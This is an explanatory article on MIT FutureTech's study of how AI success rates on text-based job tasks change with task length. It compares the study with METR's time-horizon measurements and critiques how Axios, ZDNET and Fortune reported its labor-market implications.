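# How commentators interpreted MIT FutureTech's "rising tide" study of AI and work

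## What the study measured and what it found

In April 2026 MIT FutureTech, a research program on the economics of AI, published "Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides", a study in which experienced workers graded AI answers to thousands of job tasks. *AI’s advance is steady, not sudden, study finds* (2026), an article in IBM's magazine, described the result as a steady climb that workers and businesses would find easier to anticipate. Krainer (2026), in *AI*, an issue of the market newsletter Trend Compass, took the study as further evidence that AI "might not live up to the hype".

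The study has two versions with different figures. The researchers posted the first, a preliminary paper dated March 2026, on 1 April (the April version). It is based on over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations. The second, from July 2026 (the July version), is based on 6,648 tasks and 60,845 evaluations. Anyone who commented in April or May had only the April version.

### From job descriptions to test questions

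The researchers started from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and the tasks they involve. It holds 18,786 task statements, most of them a single line. One, from restaurant work, reads "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes."

Many of these tasks are physical, and a program that only reads and writes text can do little to help with them. The researchers therefore had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, estimate whether such a program would cut the time a worker needs for each task by more than 10%. They kept the 11,768 tasks (62.6%) that met this threshold. The filter is loose, since a well-known earlier study of which jobs AI might affect used a threshold of 50%. The success rates the researchers report cover only the tasks that passed.

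One-line task statements are too vague to attempt, so GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, wrote six instances of each surviving task. Each instance was a concrete example of about 150 words or fewer, pitched at the level of an experienced worker. GPT-5 also checked that each instance represented a meaningful part of the original task, required only text, and contained all the information needed to solve it. When an instance failed, GPT-5 wrote another, up to ten times per task. The researchers dropped 232 tasks that never yielded enough valid instances, which left 11,536 tasks and 69,216 instances. These figures, from the April version, describe the pool the survey drew from. Workers had graded answers for far fewer tasks when either version came out.

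In the restaurant task, the payment system is down and a party of five wants three separate handwritten checks. Appetizers are half price before six o'clock, food and alcohol carry different taxes, one dish is free, and one guest has a gift card. Workers estimated that this takes about five minutes. In a thirty-minute instance, the task is to explain how a tutor would help a dyslexic student fix a literature essay due the next day. A four-hour instance involves preparing a 10 to 12 slide status presentation on a software project that is running late. In a one-week instance, a training specialist designs a nine-month program to turn factory employees into supervisors, on a budget of $150,000. In the April data, the median instance takes a person 2.5 hours, and one in ten takes 30 hours or more.

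### How workers graded the answers

The researchers collected answers from 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The models ranged from small open models to the strongest commercial systems of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. All received the same prompt and ran with default settings, and the researchers limited each answer to 700 words.

The graders came from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for paid surveys. They had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation. Each picked a task from a list for that occupation and checked whether the instance was understandable, realistic and representative of the task; if it wasn't, the survey replaced it. The worker then scored answers from five different models, without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take a person.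 The study's task duration is this estimate of human time, not the time the AI took.

In the April version, the researchers discarded about 34.6% of the survey responses because respondents failed attention checks, rushed, contradicted themselves or gave nearly the same score to everything. Critics have still argued that the survey may make AI progress look smoother than it is.

Scores run from 1 to 9:

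- A score of 1 means that someone would have to start again from scratch.
- Scores from 2 to 6 cover the ground between that and an answer that needs no edits.
- A score of 7 is "minimally sufficient": usable without edits and meeting the task's minimum requirements.
- A score of 8 means average quality for a human worker.
- A score of 9 means superior quality, better than the average worker would produce.

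The success rate is the share of answers that score 7 or higher, unless a stricter threshold is named. It was 60% across all 41 models and all task lengths in the April version.

The restaurant task shows how a small error can make an otherwise competent answer unusable without edits. The calamari drops from $12 to $6 at the happy-hour price, and two checks share it, so each should show $3. The researchers' example of a bad answer puts $6 on both checks. It is tidy and calculates the taxes correctly from the wrong subtotals, but it overcharges two sets of customers. The good example splits the price correctly. The study's main measure gives no partial credit for nearly correct answers.

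### The success-duration curve

The main question was how success depends on the length of the task. To answer it the researchers fitted a logistic curve, a standard tool for outcomes that are either yes or no:

log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(T)

Here T is the task duration, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Log-odds are useful because they can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The number α sets the height of the curve, and the slope β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because duration enters as a base-10 logarithm, β is the change in log-odds when a task becomes ten times as long.

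In the July version the slope is -0.27, which means that the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) fall by 0.27 when a task is ten times as long. If models succeed on a task 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and the log-odds are about 0.41. For a task ten times as long, the log-odds are about 0.14, so the success rate is about 53.4%, a drop of about 6.6 percentage points.

The April slope was -0.31, which lowers the success rate by about 7.6 points from the same start. With the April estimates for both α and β, the formula gives a success rate of about 71% on a five-minute task, 60% on a two-and-a-half-hour task and 51% on a forty-hour task. The longest task is 480 times as long as the shortest, and its success rate is 20 points lower.

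The slope barely changes when the researchers account for differences between models. It flattens to about -0.22 when they also compare tasks only within the same occupation. Task length is a poor predictor of whether a particular answer will pass. In the April version, the basic curve has a pseudo-R² below 0.01, where 0 means that the curve explains nothing.

The researchers offer one explanation of why such a curve might arise. In their account, a task contains a chain of critical steps, each dependent on the ones before, and a single fatal error spoils the result. The number of steps a model completes before making such an error varies from one attempt to the next. Success drops quickly with duration if longer tasks have much longer chains, but the curve stays flat if long tasks are mostly collections of loosely connected parts, because the chain then grows slowly. A better model can complete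 a longer chain, which raises the whole curve.

This is an interpretation that the survey did not test directly. In the same algebra, the slope also depends on the unexplained variation in how far a model gets, and more variation flattens the curve. The slope alone is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

The title's two images are shapes that progress could take, and both follow from the slope.

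If the curve of success rate against task length is steep, models succeed at nearly all tasks up to a certain length and fail at nearly all longer ones. A better model raises that limit. Tasks just past the old limit go from near-certain failure to near-certain success, while shorter tasks were already done and much longer ones remain out of reach. The researchers call this a crashing wave. For someone whose job consists of tasks in the affected range, AI looks useless until shortly before it can do them well enough.

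A flat curve means that models already succeed at a fair share of tasks of every length, and that a better model raises that share a little at every length. The researchers call this pattern a rising tide. Matthias Mertens, the study's lead author, explained it to MIT Sloan, the university's business school, by asking people to imagine standing on a beach, where a crashing wave knocks a few of them over while a rising tide brings the water up around everyone. The researchers treat crashing waves and rising tides as ends of a continuum, and a flat curve can still rise quickly.

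The study's evidence for a rising tide is that the slope is flat and that newer models have a higher curve with almost the same slope. In the April version, the slope was -0.32 for models released before 2025 and -0.31 for those released in 2025. The two fitted curves imply that the newer models score about 7 points higher on five-minute tasks, 8 on one-hour tasks and 9 on forty-hour tasks. Model size makes a less even difference, with large models beating small ones by about 10 points on five-minute tasks but only 6 on forty-hour tasks.

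The idea of a crashing wave came from earlier work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on tasks of increasing length. METR had found that performance fell much more sharply as tasks got longer. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the April version, described METR's work as evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years. When the FutureTech researchers re-estimated METR's curves, they got a slope of -1.08. At that slope, a 60% success rate drops by about 26 percentage points when a task is ten times longer, compared with 7.6 points in FutureTech's April data.

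The researchers think METR's curve is steeper mainly because METR tested a different kind of work. It used mostly software and research problems with a definite right answer, such as finding a subtle bug, while much of the FutureTech survey consists of plans, advice and documents that can be acceptable in many ways. METR's set also includes tasks that take a person only seconds, which almost any model can do. These could steepen the curve, but leaving out the shortest ones changed the slope only to -0.99. If the researchers are right about the kind of work, the two results are compatible, and the rising tide describes ordinary text work better than it describes programming problems. The slope also varies between job families in the FutureTech data, though it is shallow in most of them.

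### How fast the tide is rising

To measure how quickly models improved, the researchers used only the leading models from each quarter between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, and added release date to the formula. In the April version, a release date one year later adds 0.369 to the log-odds of success, which multiplies the odds by about 1.45. At that rate, a 60% success rate on a task would rise to about 68% in a year.

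The gain is constant in log-odds, so in percentage points it shrinks as success approaches 100%. Going from 50% to 60% takes much less time than going from 90% to nearly 100%. The researchers also express the pace as the time it takes to halve the failure rate, which they put at 2.4 to 3.2 years in the April version.

Progress looks more dramatic when measured by doubling time, which is how long it takes for newer models to reach the same success rate on tasks twice as long. For the leading models in the April version, doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.12. New releases raise the log-odds by 0.369 a year, so they offset that drop in 3.8 months.

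The doubling time depends on the slope of the curve as much as on the pace of improvement. When the curve is nearly flat, a tiny rise in success rates means that AI reaches a given success rate on far longer tasks. The doubling time is then very short, even though AI can do hardly any more work. The researchers make this point themselves and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. Their doubling time of 3.8 months is at the fast end of METR's estimates, partly because their curve is so much flatter. The flat curve also means that the length of task AI can "handle" depends heavily on the standard used. In the April version, the leading models of early 2024 had a 50% success rate on tasks of about three hours if a score of 7 was enough, but on tasks of nine minutes if an 8 was required.

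### The April and July versions compared

| | April version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Evaluations | over 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Slope of the success-duration curve | -0.31 | -0.27 |
| Headline trend, second quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 50% to 65% success on tasks of 3 to 4 hours | 60% to 70% success on tasks of 1.5 hours |
| Doubling time | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
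| Projection for most text-based tasks, at minimally sufficient quality | 80–95% success by 2029 | 88–97% success by 2030 |

The July version has about twice as many tasks and more than three times as many evaluations. The slope came out slightly flatter, so the extra data strengthened the case for a rising tide.

The April headline trend of 50% to 65% and the July trend of 60% to 70% are closer than they look. They describe tasks of different lengths, so the difference between them doesn't show that progress was slower than the researchers first thought. For a task of an hour and a half, the April formula gives about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 and 70% in the third quarter of 2025, which matches the July headline. For a three-hour task, it gives roughly 57% and 68%, so the April headline's starting point of 50% looks a little low. Elsewhere in the April version, the researchers put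 the gain over the whole period at 8 to 11 points, which is safer to use than the 15 points their headline implies.

The fall in the doubling time from 3.8 to 2.7 months is also weak evidence of faster progress, because a flatter curve alone shortens the doubling time.

The July projection is for a year later than the April one. One more year at the April pace would turn 80–95% into about 85–96%, so the July range of 88–97% is only slightly more optimistic. The April range reflects differences between tasks, and neither range is a margin of error. The April range runs roughly from the tasks on which models did worst at the start of the period to those on which they did best. A task of a few hours, which is typical of the survey, would reach close to 90% in 2029.

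The July version also projects success rates under stricter standards, reaching 85–96% at average quality (a score of 8 or higher) and 78–91% at superior quality (a score of 9) by 2030. Superior quality requires the largest improvement, since the April curves imply that models released in 2025 earned a 9 on only about three in ten one-hour tasks. The split of answers by exact score led some readers to describe AI's work as mostly just good enough.

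### What the researchers caution against

The projections extend a past trend, and the researchers describe them in the April version as an upper bound. They forecast several years ahead from six quarters of data, which include no model released after August 2025. The researchers say progress might slow because computing power for the leading models has already grown by several orders of magnitude and may become too expensive to keep scaling, improvements in algorithms may be slowing, and hardware is approaching physical limits. They add that the choice of formula affects the forecast most near 100%, where the projected rates lie, though an alternative formula gave similar results. Even on the optimistic trend, they expect near-perfect performance on most text tasks to take years longer, which matters wherever a single mistake has serious consequences.

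The study covers only text tasks in which the prompt contained everything the model needed. No instance required the model to open a file, navigate a company's software, or ask a colleague a question. The April sample also leaned toward white-collar work and slightly toward lower-paid occupations, because those workers were easier to recruit. The researchers think it plausible that jobs that are hard to survey are also hard to automate. If so, the April success rates are somewhat too high for text work as a whole.

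Finally, the study measures capability, not adoption. A success rate of 60% does not mean that employers can or should hand over 60% of the tasks. Someone has to collect the information that the survey supplied ready-made, connect the AI to existing systems, and check whether all this costs less than the person now doing the work. Thompson (2026), who co-wrote the study, argued in November in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that firms will give work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, and that a demonstration that it can do the job will not be enough. Losing some tasks to AI also does not settle what happens to the worker, since wages and employment in an occupation can rise or fall depending on which tasks are left.

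## The authors: progress is fast, but people can see it coming

MIT FutureTech announced the April version on 6 April, writing in the headline that the research "overturns prior view" on how AI could overtake human workers. The post begins with a forecast by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027. MIT FutureTech also cited evidence that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, which is hard to reconcile with that forecast. The sudden surges in METR's results suggested that both could be true, in which case today's failures offer little reassurance and AI could catch workers by surprise.

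The study found that such surges are the exception. "This isn't inherently protective for workers, tides could still rise quickly," Neil Thompson, its senior author, said in an MIT FutureTech post, but workers and policymakers who monitor progress "should be able to see AI improvement coming". His statement doesn't specify how much time they would have. The same post called 2027 too early for AI to broadly surpass human workers and projected 80% success on most tasks by 2029, the bottom of the April version's range of 80–95%.

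Early coverage said that a rising tide gives workers longer to adapt because they can see it coming. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) made this point on 2 April, though it also quoted the researchers on "potentially substantial labor-market impacts". Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, which helped to found FutureTech, called the pattern good news for the same reason. Crashing waves would instead bring what the April version of the study called "harsh surprises for human workers".

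In the July version of *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) are more specific about timing and less reassuring, calling the pattern a "double-edged sword". They expect AI to improve over several years rather than suddenly overtake people on large groups of tasks from one year to the next, so they think governments still have time to build institutions that can handle the disruption. The downside, which the April announcement doesn't mention, is that AI is getting better at nearly all text work, so workers can't escape the pressure for long by moving to text tasks that are currently harder for AI. The researchers advise governments to prepare for change across many occupations, as well as for sudden job losses in a few.

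By August, the authors were again emphasizing that people have time to adapt. "The key point is that this gives us time," Matthias Mertens told Murray in *How will AI automation hit*, the MIT Sloan article with the beach comparison. "Because the change is gradual, there is a window to adapt." Murray notes that the projections are an upper bound, but closes by saying there is time to prepare. Thompson made a similar argument in October in a podcast interview with Lorica (2026), *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, adding that adoption lags behind what AI can do.

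The authors claim that people will see the change coming and will have several years to respond. Both claims depend on the contrast with METR.

### METR's time horizons

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete more than a hundred tasks, and uses the time they take as a measure of difficulty. It gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models with tools that let them work through many steps. Each agent attempts each task six times, and the scoring is mostly automatic. METR then fits a logistic curve of success against human time for each model, much as FutureTech did. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

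According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI with a two-hour time horizon has roughly even odds of completing software tasks that would take a skilled person, new to the project, two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI can work alone, as the name might suggest, and when the AI succeeds it is usually several times faster than the person. METR doesn't count work as long just because there is a lot of it, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as one-hour tasks. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

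GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives its 80% horizon as only 25 minutes. Those two points imply a slope of about -1.9, compared with the -1.08 that FutureTech re-estimated from METR's data. A likely reason for the gap is that a single curve fitted to strong and weak models together is flatter than the curve for any one of them.

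Even the steeper slope of -1.9 is more gradual than a cliff. At that slope, GPT-5's success rate would fall from 90% on tasks of about nine minutes to 10% on tasks of about 34 hours. At -1.08, the same fall would take a more than 10,000-fold increase in task length. METR also doesn't claim that its pattern holds across the economy. It found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. "Overturns" is therefore too strong a word for finding a different pattern in a different body of work.

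METR's trend has also sped up since its first paper in 2025. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks, and the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. For models released since 2023, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's doubling time as about 129 days, or a little over four months, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

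The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), covers much longer tasks. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The best models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Since 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is inside the earlier interval, the lower number is not good evidence of a further speed-up.

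The doubling time seems to be one of the more robust numbers in this field. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the human experts take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

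### Why a flat curve is not a slow one

The authors go from a flat success-duration curve to gradual change, and from gradual change to advance warning. But in their own model, the pace of improvement on a given task does not depend on how flat the curve is. The July version gives the yearly gain in the success rate as:

yearly gain = δ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the current success rate and δ is the yearly rise in log-odds, for short and long tasks alike, as new leading models come out. The slope β does not appear because it determines how much success rates differ between short and long tasks at any given time.

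The April version put δ at 0.369. The July version reports yearly gains of 7.9 to 10 percentage points. The yearly gain is about δ × p × (1 − p), and p × (1 − p) is at most 0.25, so a 10-point gain requires a δ of at least 0.4. At that value, a task at 50% gains about 10 points a year, while a task at 10% or 90% gains about 3.6.

The rest of the arithmetic is this reference's own. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% means raising the log-odds from -2.2 to 2.2, an increase of 4.4. At 0.4 a year, that takes about 11 years.

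METR publishes a doubling time in place of δ, but the slope converts one into the other. With a slope of -1.08, doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds by 1.08 × log₁₀(2), or about 0.325. If newer models make up that loss every 3.6 months, they gain 0.325 × 12 / 3.6, or about 1.08 log-odds a year. (It is a coincidence that this matches the size of the slope.)

| Slope and pace | Yearly gain in log-odds | Time from 10% to 90% success |
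|---|---|---|
| FutureTech, July version | 0.40 | 11 years |
| METR, slope -1.08, doubling every 7 months | 0.56 | 8 years |
| METR, slope -1.08, doubling every 4 months | 0.98 | 4.5 years |
| METR, slope -1.08, doubling every 3.6 months | 1.08 | 4 years |
| METR, GPT-5's slope of -1.9, doubling every 3.6 months | 1.9 | 2.3 years |

The METR rows are rough because they combine slopes from older models with doubling times that include newer ones. The last row is probably closer to what someone following the best model at any given time would see, because they would not be averaging weak and strong models.

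AI's success rate is rising more slowly on FutureTech's tasks than on METR's, measured by the yearly gain in log-odds, so the authors are right that the people doing those tasks would get more notice. FutureTech's doubling time, 2.7 months in the July version, is shorter than METR's latest, which would suggest the opposite. But it is shorter only because success on FutureTech's tasks falls slowly as they get longer, so a small gain in success greatly increases the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate.

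If FutureTech's curve were as steep as METR's but δ were still 0.4, each task would still take 11 years to go from 10% to 90% success, but longer tasks would lag further behind shorter ones. A task ten times as long as another would reach the same success rate 2.7 years later, compared with about eight months later on FutureTech's actual curve.

If the curve stayed flat and δ rose to 2, almost every kind of text task would go from 10% to 90% in a little over two years, with the long tasks only weeks behind the short ones. This would still be a rising tide by the study's definition, but it would give most workers less notice than METR's wave at its current pace, unless the steeper slope in the last row is right.

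METR's data contain a small example of this. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's curves without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between two and thirty minutes. A model that could do the three-minute tasks was therefore already close to doing the thirty-minute ones, and a modest gain in ability could move its time horizon through that whole range. The flat stretch made the advance broader and would have made it look faster on METR's chart.

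A steep curve even has an advantage over a flat one, because it can give workers a short but fairly precise warning. If AI becomes able to do tasks in order of length and the doubling time is steady, people whose work comes in eight-hour pieces can watch how AI does on one-hour tasks. Eight hours is three doublings from one hour, so at 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach the same success rate on their work about 11 months later. With a flat curve, tasks follow this order much less closely.

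Someone whose tasks have a 50% success rate can try an AI model and get a usable answer about half the time, without having heard of METR or doublings. This partial success is the best argument for the authors' view, and it holds as long as tasks spend years in the middle of the range, which again requires a small δ.

The flat curve directly supports the concern that workers will gain little time by moving to longer tasks, if AI is improving at tasks of every length together. The same goes for moving between occupations. In the July version, success rates range from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69% for text tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. Murray infers that AI is advancing at different rates across occupations and that workers in some have more time to adapt. But the July version finds that newer models bring broadly similar gains in most job families, so occupations differ mostly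 in their current success rates, not in how fast those rates are rising. If success rates rise by 0.4 log-odds a year, legal work is about two years behind repair work.

### What the warning rests on

The 11 years cover the whole rise from low to high success rates, and most text tasks are already well into that rise. In the July version, the leading models of the third quarter of 2025 succeeded on about 70% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. At 0.4 a year, going from 70% to 90% takes about 3.4 years, so they would reach 90% around the start of 2029. That fits the researchers' "several years", though more than one of those years has already passed.

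These are also averages over many tasks, and an average can rise smoothly while individual tasks flip. On METR's tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As models improve, some of the tasks they always fail will become tasks they always complete, perhaps abruptly, while the average only edges upward. FutureTech's equation gives every task of the same length the same chance of success with a given model, and the survey didn't have the same model attempt a task repeatedly. The results therefore can't distinguish an occupation in which a model succeeds half the time on every task from one in which it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the others. A person who does a wide mix of tasks would notice a gradual change in either case, but a person who does one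 thing all day might see a sudden one.

This depends on whether δ stays near 0.4. The researchers' caveats, like Thompson's to MIT FutureTech in April, concern a possible slowdown, and they pay less attention to the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Their newest model dates from August 2025, and there is some evidence of acceleration since then. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on AECI, a benchmark measure, had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI was probably behind much of the gain but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

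If the same acceleration applied to FutureTech's tasks, δ would be about 0.76, and the climb from 70% to 90% would take 1.8 years instead of 3.4. But it may well not apply in full. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on those than on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported, for instance, that the models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. Much of the work in FutureTech's survey can't be checked automatically either. Nobody has yet rerun the survey on 2026 models, so the size of δ for ordinary text work since August 2025 is unknown.

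Even people who follow the measurements closely get the timing wrong. On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Less than two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous model, and Cotra called the software forecasts "much too conservative". By November the best models had horizons of around a work week on METR's new set of tasks. Although Cotra had unusually good information, foresaw the direction and allowed for some acceleration, progress still came sooner than forecast.

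The measurements can also lag behind AI progress. By May 2026, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its test had too few tasks that long. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Asking workers to grade answers avoids that problem but is slow. FutureTech began its survey in September 2025 and published the July version about 11 months after the newest model in it was released. At 0.4 log-odds a year, a success rate of 70% would have risen to about 77% in that time. At METR's latest pace, with the slope of -1.08, it would have reached about 86%.

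## Axios: AI will change jobs, not replace workers en masse

The authors said that workers would have time to adapt, but the news site Axios went further. Its article *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative*, published on 2 April, a day after the researchers posted the April version, credits them with showing that AI will change how people work but is "not going to replace them en masse". Axios presented this as an answer to "fear-based narratives" from some AI leaders.

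Axios's evidence was mostly the study's success rates, which were 50% in 2024, 65% in 2025 and a projected 80–95% by 2029. Legal work had the lowest rate, at 47%, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 73%. Axios also warned that "good enough" work is not the same as reliable work, and that building AI into a company's work is hard and expensive. Its examples of unreliable work were an error-filled report that Deloitte produced with AI for a Canadian province, and the payments company Klarna's retreat from AI-led customer service. Employers had cited AI for 10% of job cuts in February, but Axios noted that some people suspect "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for cuts that are part of a broader restructuring.

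These caveats help explain why AI had not replaced many workers by April 2026. They are weaker support for the prediction that it won't replace workers en masse, because the same article includes a projection that AI's success rate will reach 80–95% within about three years. Axios's closing line, "For now, AI isn't replacing jobs", is therefore easier to defend than its opening line.

### Half of the tasks, or half of the attempts

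Axios wrote that models could complete roughly 50% of text-based tasks in 2024 and 65% in 2025. In the April version, Mertens and colleagues give these figures as approximate success rates on tasks that take a person three to four hours, not shares of all text-based tasks. By the third quarter of 2025, the leading models succeeded about 70% of the time on one-hour tasks, 65% on tasks of three to four hours and 50% on week-long tasks.

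A success rate also measures how often attempts at a task succeed. If half of the answers to a typical task are usable, and nobody knows in advance which half, someone has to check them all. "AI can do half of the tasks" suggests instead that an employer could hand over that half and keep people for the rest. Axios's wording of the 2029 projection has the same problem. It describes AI as handling 80–95% of tasks, while the researchers projected that most tasks would reach a success rate in that range.

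The mistake makes the numbers more alarming than the article's conclusion. If AI could take over 80–95% of text-based tasks by 2029, employers would seem to have little reason to keep paying as many people to do them. The correct reading leaves more work for people, at least in checking AI's output.

Axios also made the survey sound broader than it was. It wrote that the researchers identified 11,500 tasks and that workers graded more than 17,000 answers, without mentioning that the answers covered only some of the tasks. Each worker graded five answers to one instance, so the 17,205 grades in the April version cover about 3,400 instances. The figures for single fields come from few answers, 250 for legal work and 120 for repair. With 120 answers, the margin of error is about eight percentage points if every answer counts as independent, and probably larger because each worker graded five.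 In the July version, which had 600 answers for legal work and 920 for repair, the gap between the two fields shrank from 26 points to 19.

### ZDNET and Fortune were more careful

On the same day as Axios, ZDNET wrote that AI's impact "may take longer to fully reach the workforce", and that even a slightly longer horizon could determine how many workers get the chance to learn new skills. This is a claim about timing, and it leaves open the possibility of large job losses later.

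Three days later, Fortune published *AI angst mutates into ‘FOBO’ as Fear of Becoming Obsolete takes over*, in which Lichtenberg (2026) described AI's advance as "a slow, rising flood" and "not the overnight apocalypse" of the headlines, and called workers' fears premature rather than irrational. The article also includes qualifications that Axios left out or mentioned only in passing: high success rates on tasks don't automatically displace workers, the researchers regard their projection as an upper bound, and they stress that "gradualism is not inherently protective".

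Lichtenberg got one important number wrong, putting the yearly gain in success rates at 15 to 16 percentage points. The figure in the study's April version is 8 to 11. At 15 points a year, a success rate of 65% in late 2025 would reach 100% in early 2028, a much more abrupt change than Lichtenberg meant to describe.

The article also reports that Goldman Sachs economists, using Census Bureau data, estimated in March 2026 that fewer than 19% of US establishments had adopted AI, and expected the share to reach 22.3% six months later. These are percentages of workplaces, most of which are small. If large employers adopt first, the percentage of people who work somewhere that uses AI is higher.

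### What the researchers tested

The coverage conflates three claims: that AI is getting better at tasks gradually, that employers will adopt it gradually, and that employment will not fall sharply. The researchers tested only the first. They collected no data on what employers bought or whom they hired or let go.

In a footnote to the April version, Mertens and colleagues warn that their findings "will not translate directly to shares of job automation". They write that adoption could take much longer than the growth in capabilities, and leave it to future work to explain why firms' use of AI is limited despite its high scores. The July version, which Axios could not have seen, includes two statements that do not come from the survey. It says that "substantial labor market disruption in the near future" is possible and that many jobs may be rearranged rather than disappear.

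Even if AI improves gradually, many employers could adopt it at the same time, because they may be waiting for the same level of reliability or the same price. Gradual adoption could still reduce employment, since an occupation can shrink a little every year for decades. Employers could also adopt AI quickly without cutting jobs, if cheaper work brings in enough new customers. Employment data so far don't contradict Axios's claim. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that unemployment since 2022 had risen no faster among the workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed. But this is weak evidence about what will happen once many more firms use AI.

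### From tasks to jobs: the accounting clerk

In the July version, models succeeded 63.9% of the time on text tasks in office and administrative support. This doesn't mean AI could do 63.9% of an office worker's job, let alone replace 63.9% of office workers. A job is a bundle of tasks, and some are hard to separate from the others. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labor markets price jobs, not tasks, so AI's effect on an occupation depends partly on how costly it is to break up the bundle.

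Radiology is the usual example. Ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and that radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against the patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign the report. An aging population accounts for some of the demand, though, so the shortage isn't due only to the mix of tasks in the job.

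Accounting clerks are a more useful case for judging Axios's claim, because computers took over much of their work long enough ago for the effects to be measured. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared US occupations in 1980 and 2018. Clerks used to spend much of their time recording transactions, reconciling bank statements and compiling tables. Software took over many of the simpler tasks, while people kept the difficult reconciliations and the problem-solving. Over that period, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell about 32%, from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose 39%, from $13.07 to $18.17.

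Both of the outcomes Axios contrasted, redefining jobs and replacing workers, happened in this occupation. The job became more skilled and better paid, and half a million fewer people did it. The decline averages about 1% a year, so perhaps no single year looked like mass replacement. If hours per worker stayed the same, total pay in the occupation fell by only about 5%, but it went to a much smaller group.

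Inventory clerks also did a lot of routine work that computers could take over, but their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour, the opposite of what happened in accounting. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, attribute the difference to which tasks were automated. Scanners and inventory systems took the tasks that had required training, such as tracking stock and calculating prices, and left mostly counting and shelving. More people could do what remained, so more entered the occupation and pay fell. In accounting, software took the easier tasks, so fewer people were qualified for what remained, and those who were could command higher pay.

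Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between occupations), wages rose by 18%, while employment tended to fall. They measured expertise by how specialized the vocabulary in each task description was, which avoids judging the tasks themselves but is still a proxy. Separately, occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink.

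Autor and Thompson acknowledge another plausible reason for the decline in accounting clerks. Companies may need only so much bookkeeping, and therefore employ fewer clerks when each one gets more done. Similarly, the growth of online retail probably created some of the inventory jobs. The comparison is good evidence that automation doesn't affect every occupation the same way, but it can't show exactly how much of either change came from the tasks that computers took over.

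The effect on accounting clerks today depends largely on which of their remaining tasks AI can do reliably. If AI takes over the remaining data entry and standard reports, the old trend could continue, with fewer clerks on higher pay. If it takes over the difficult reconciliations and leaves clerks to chase missing invoices, more people could do the job and pay would probably fall. The overall success rate for office work doesn't indicate which outcome is more likely, because it averages easy and expert tasks together.

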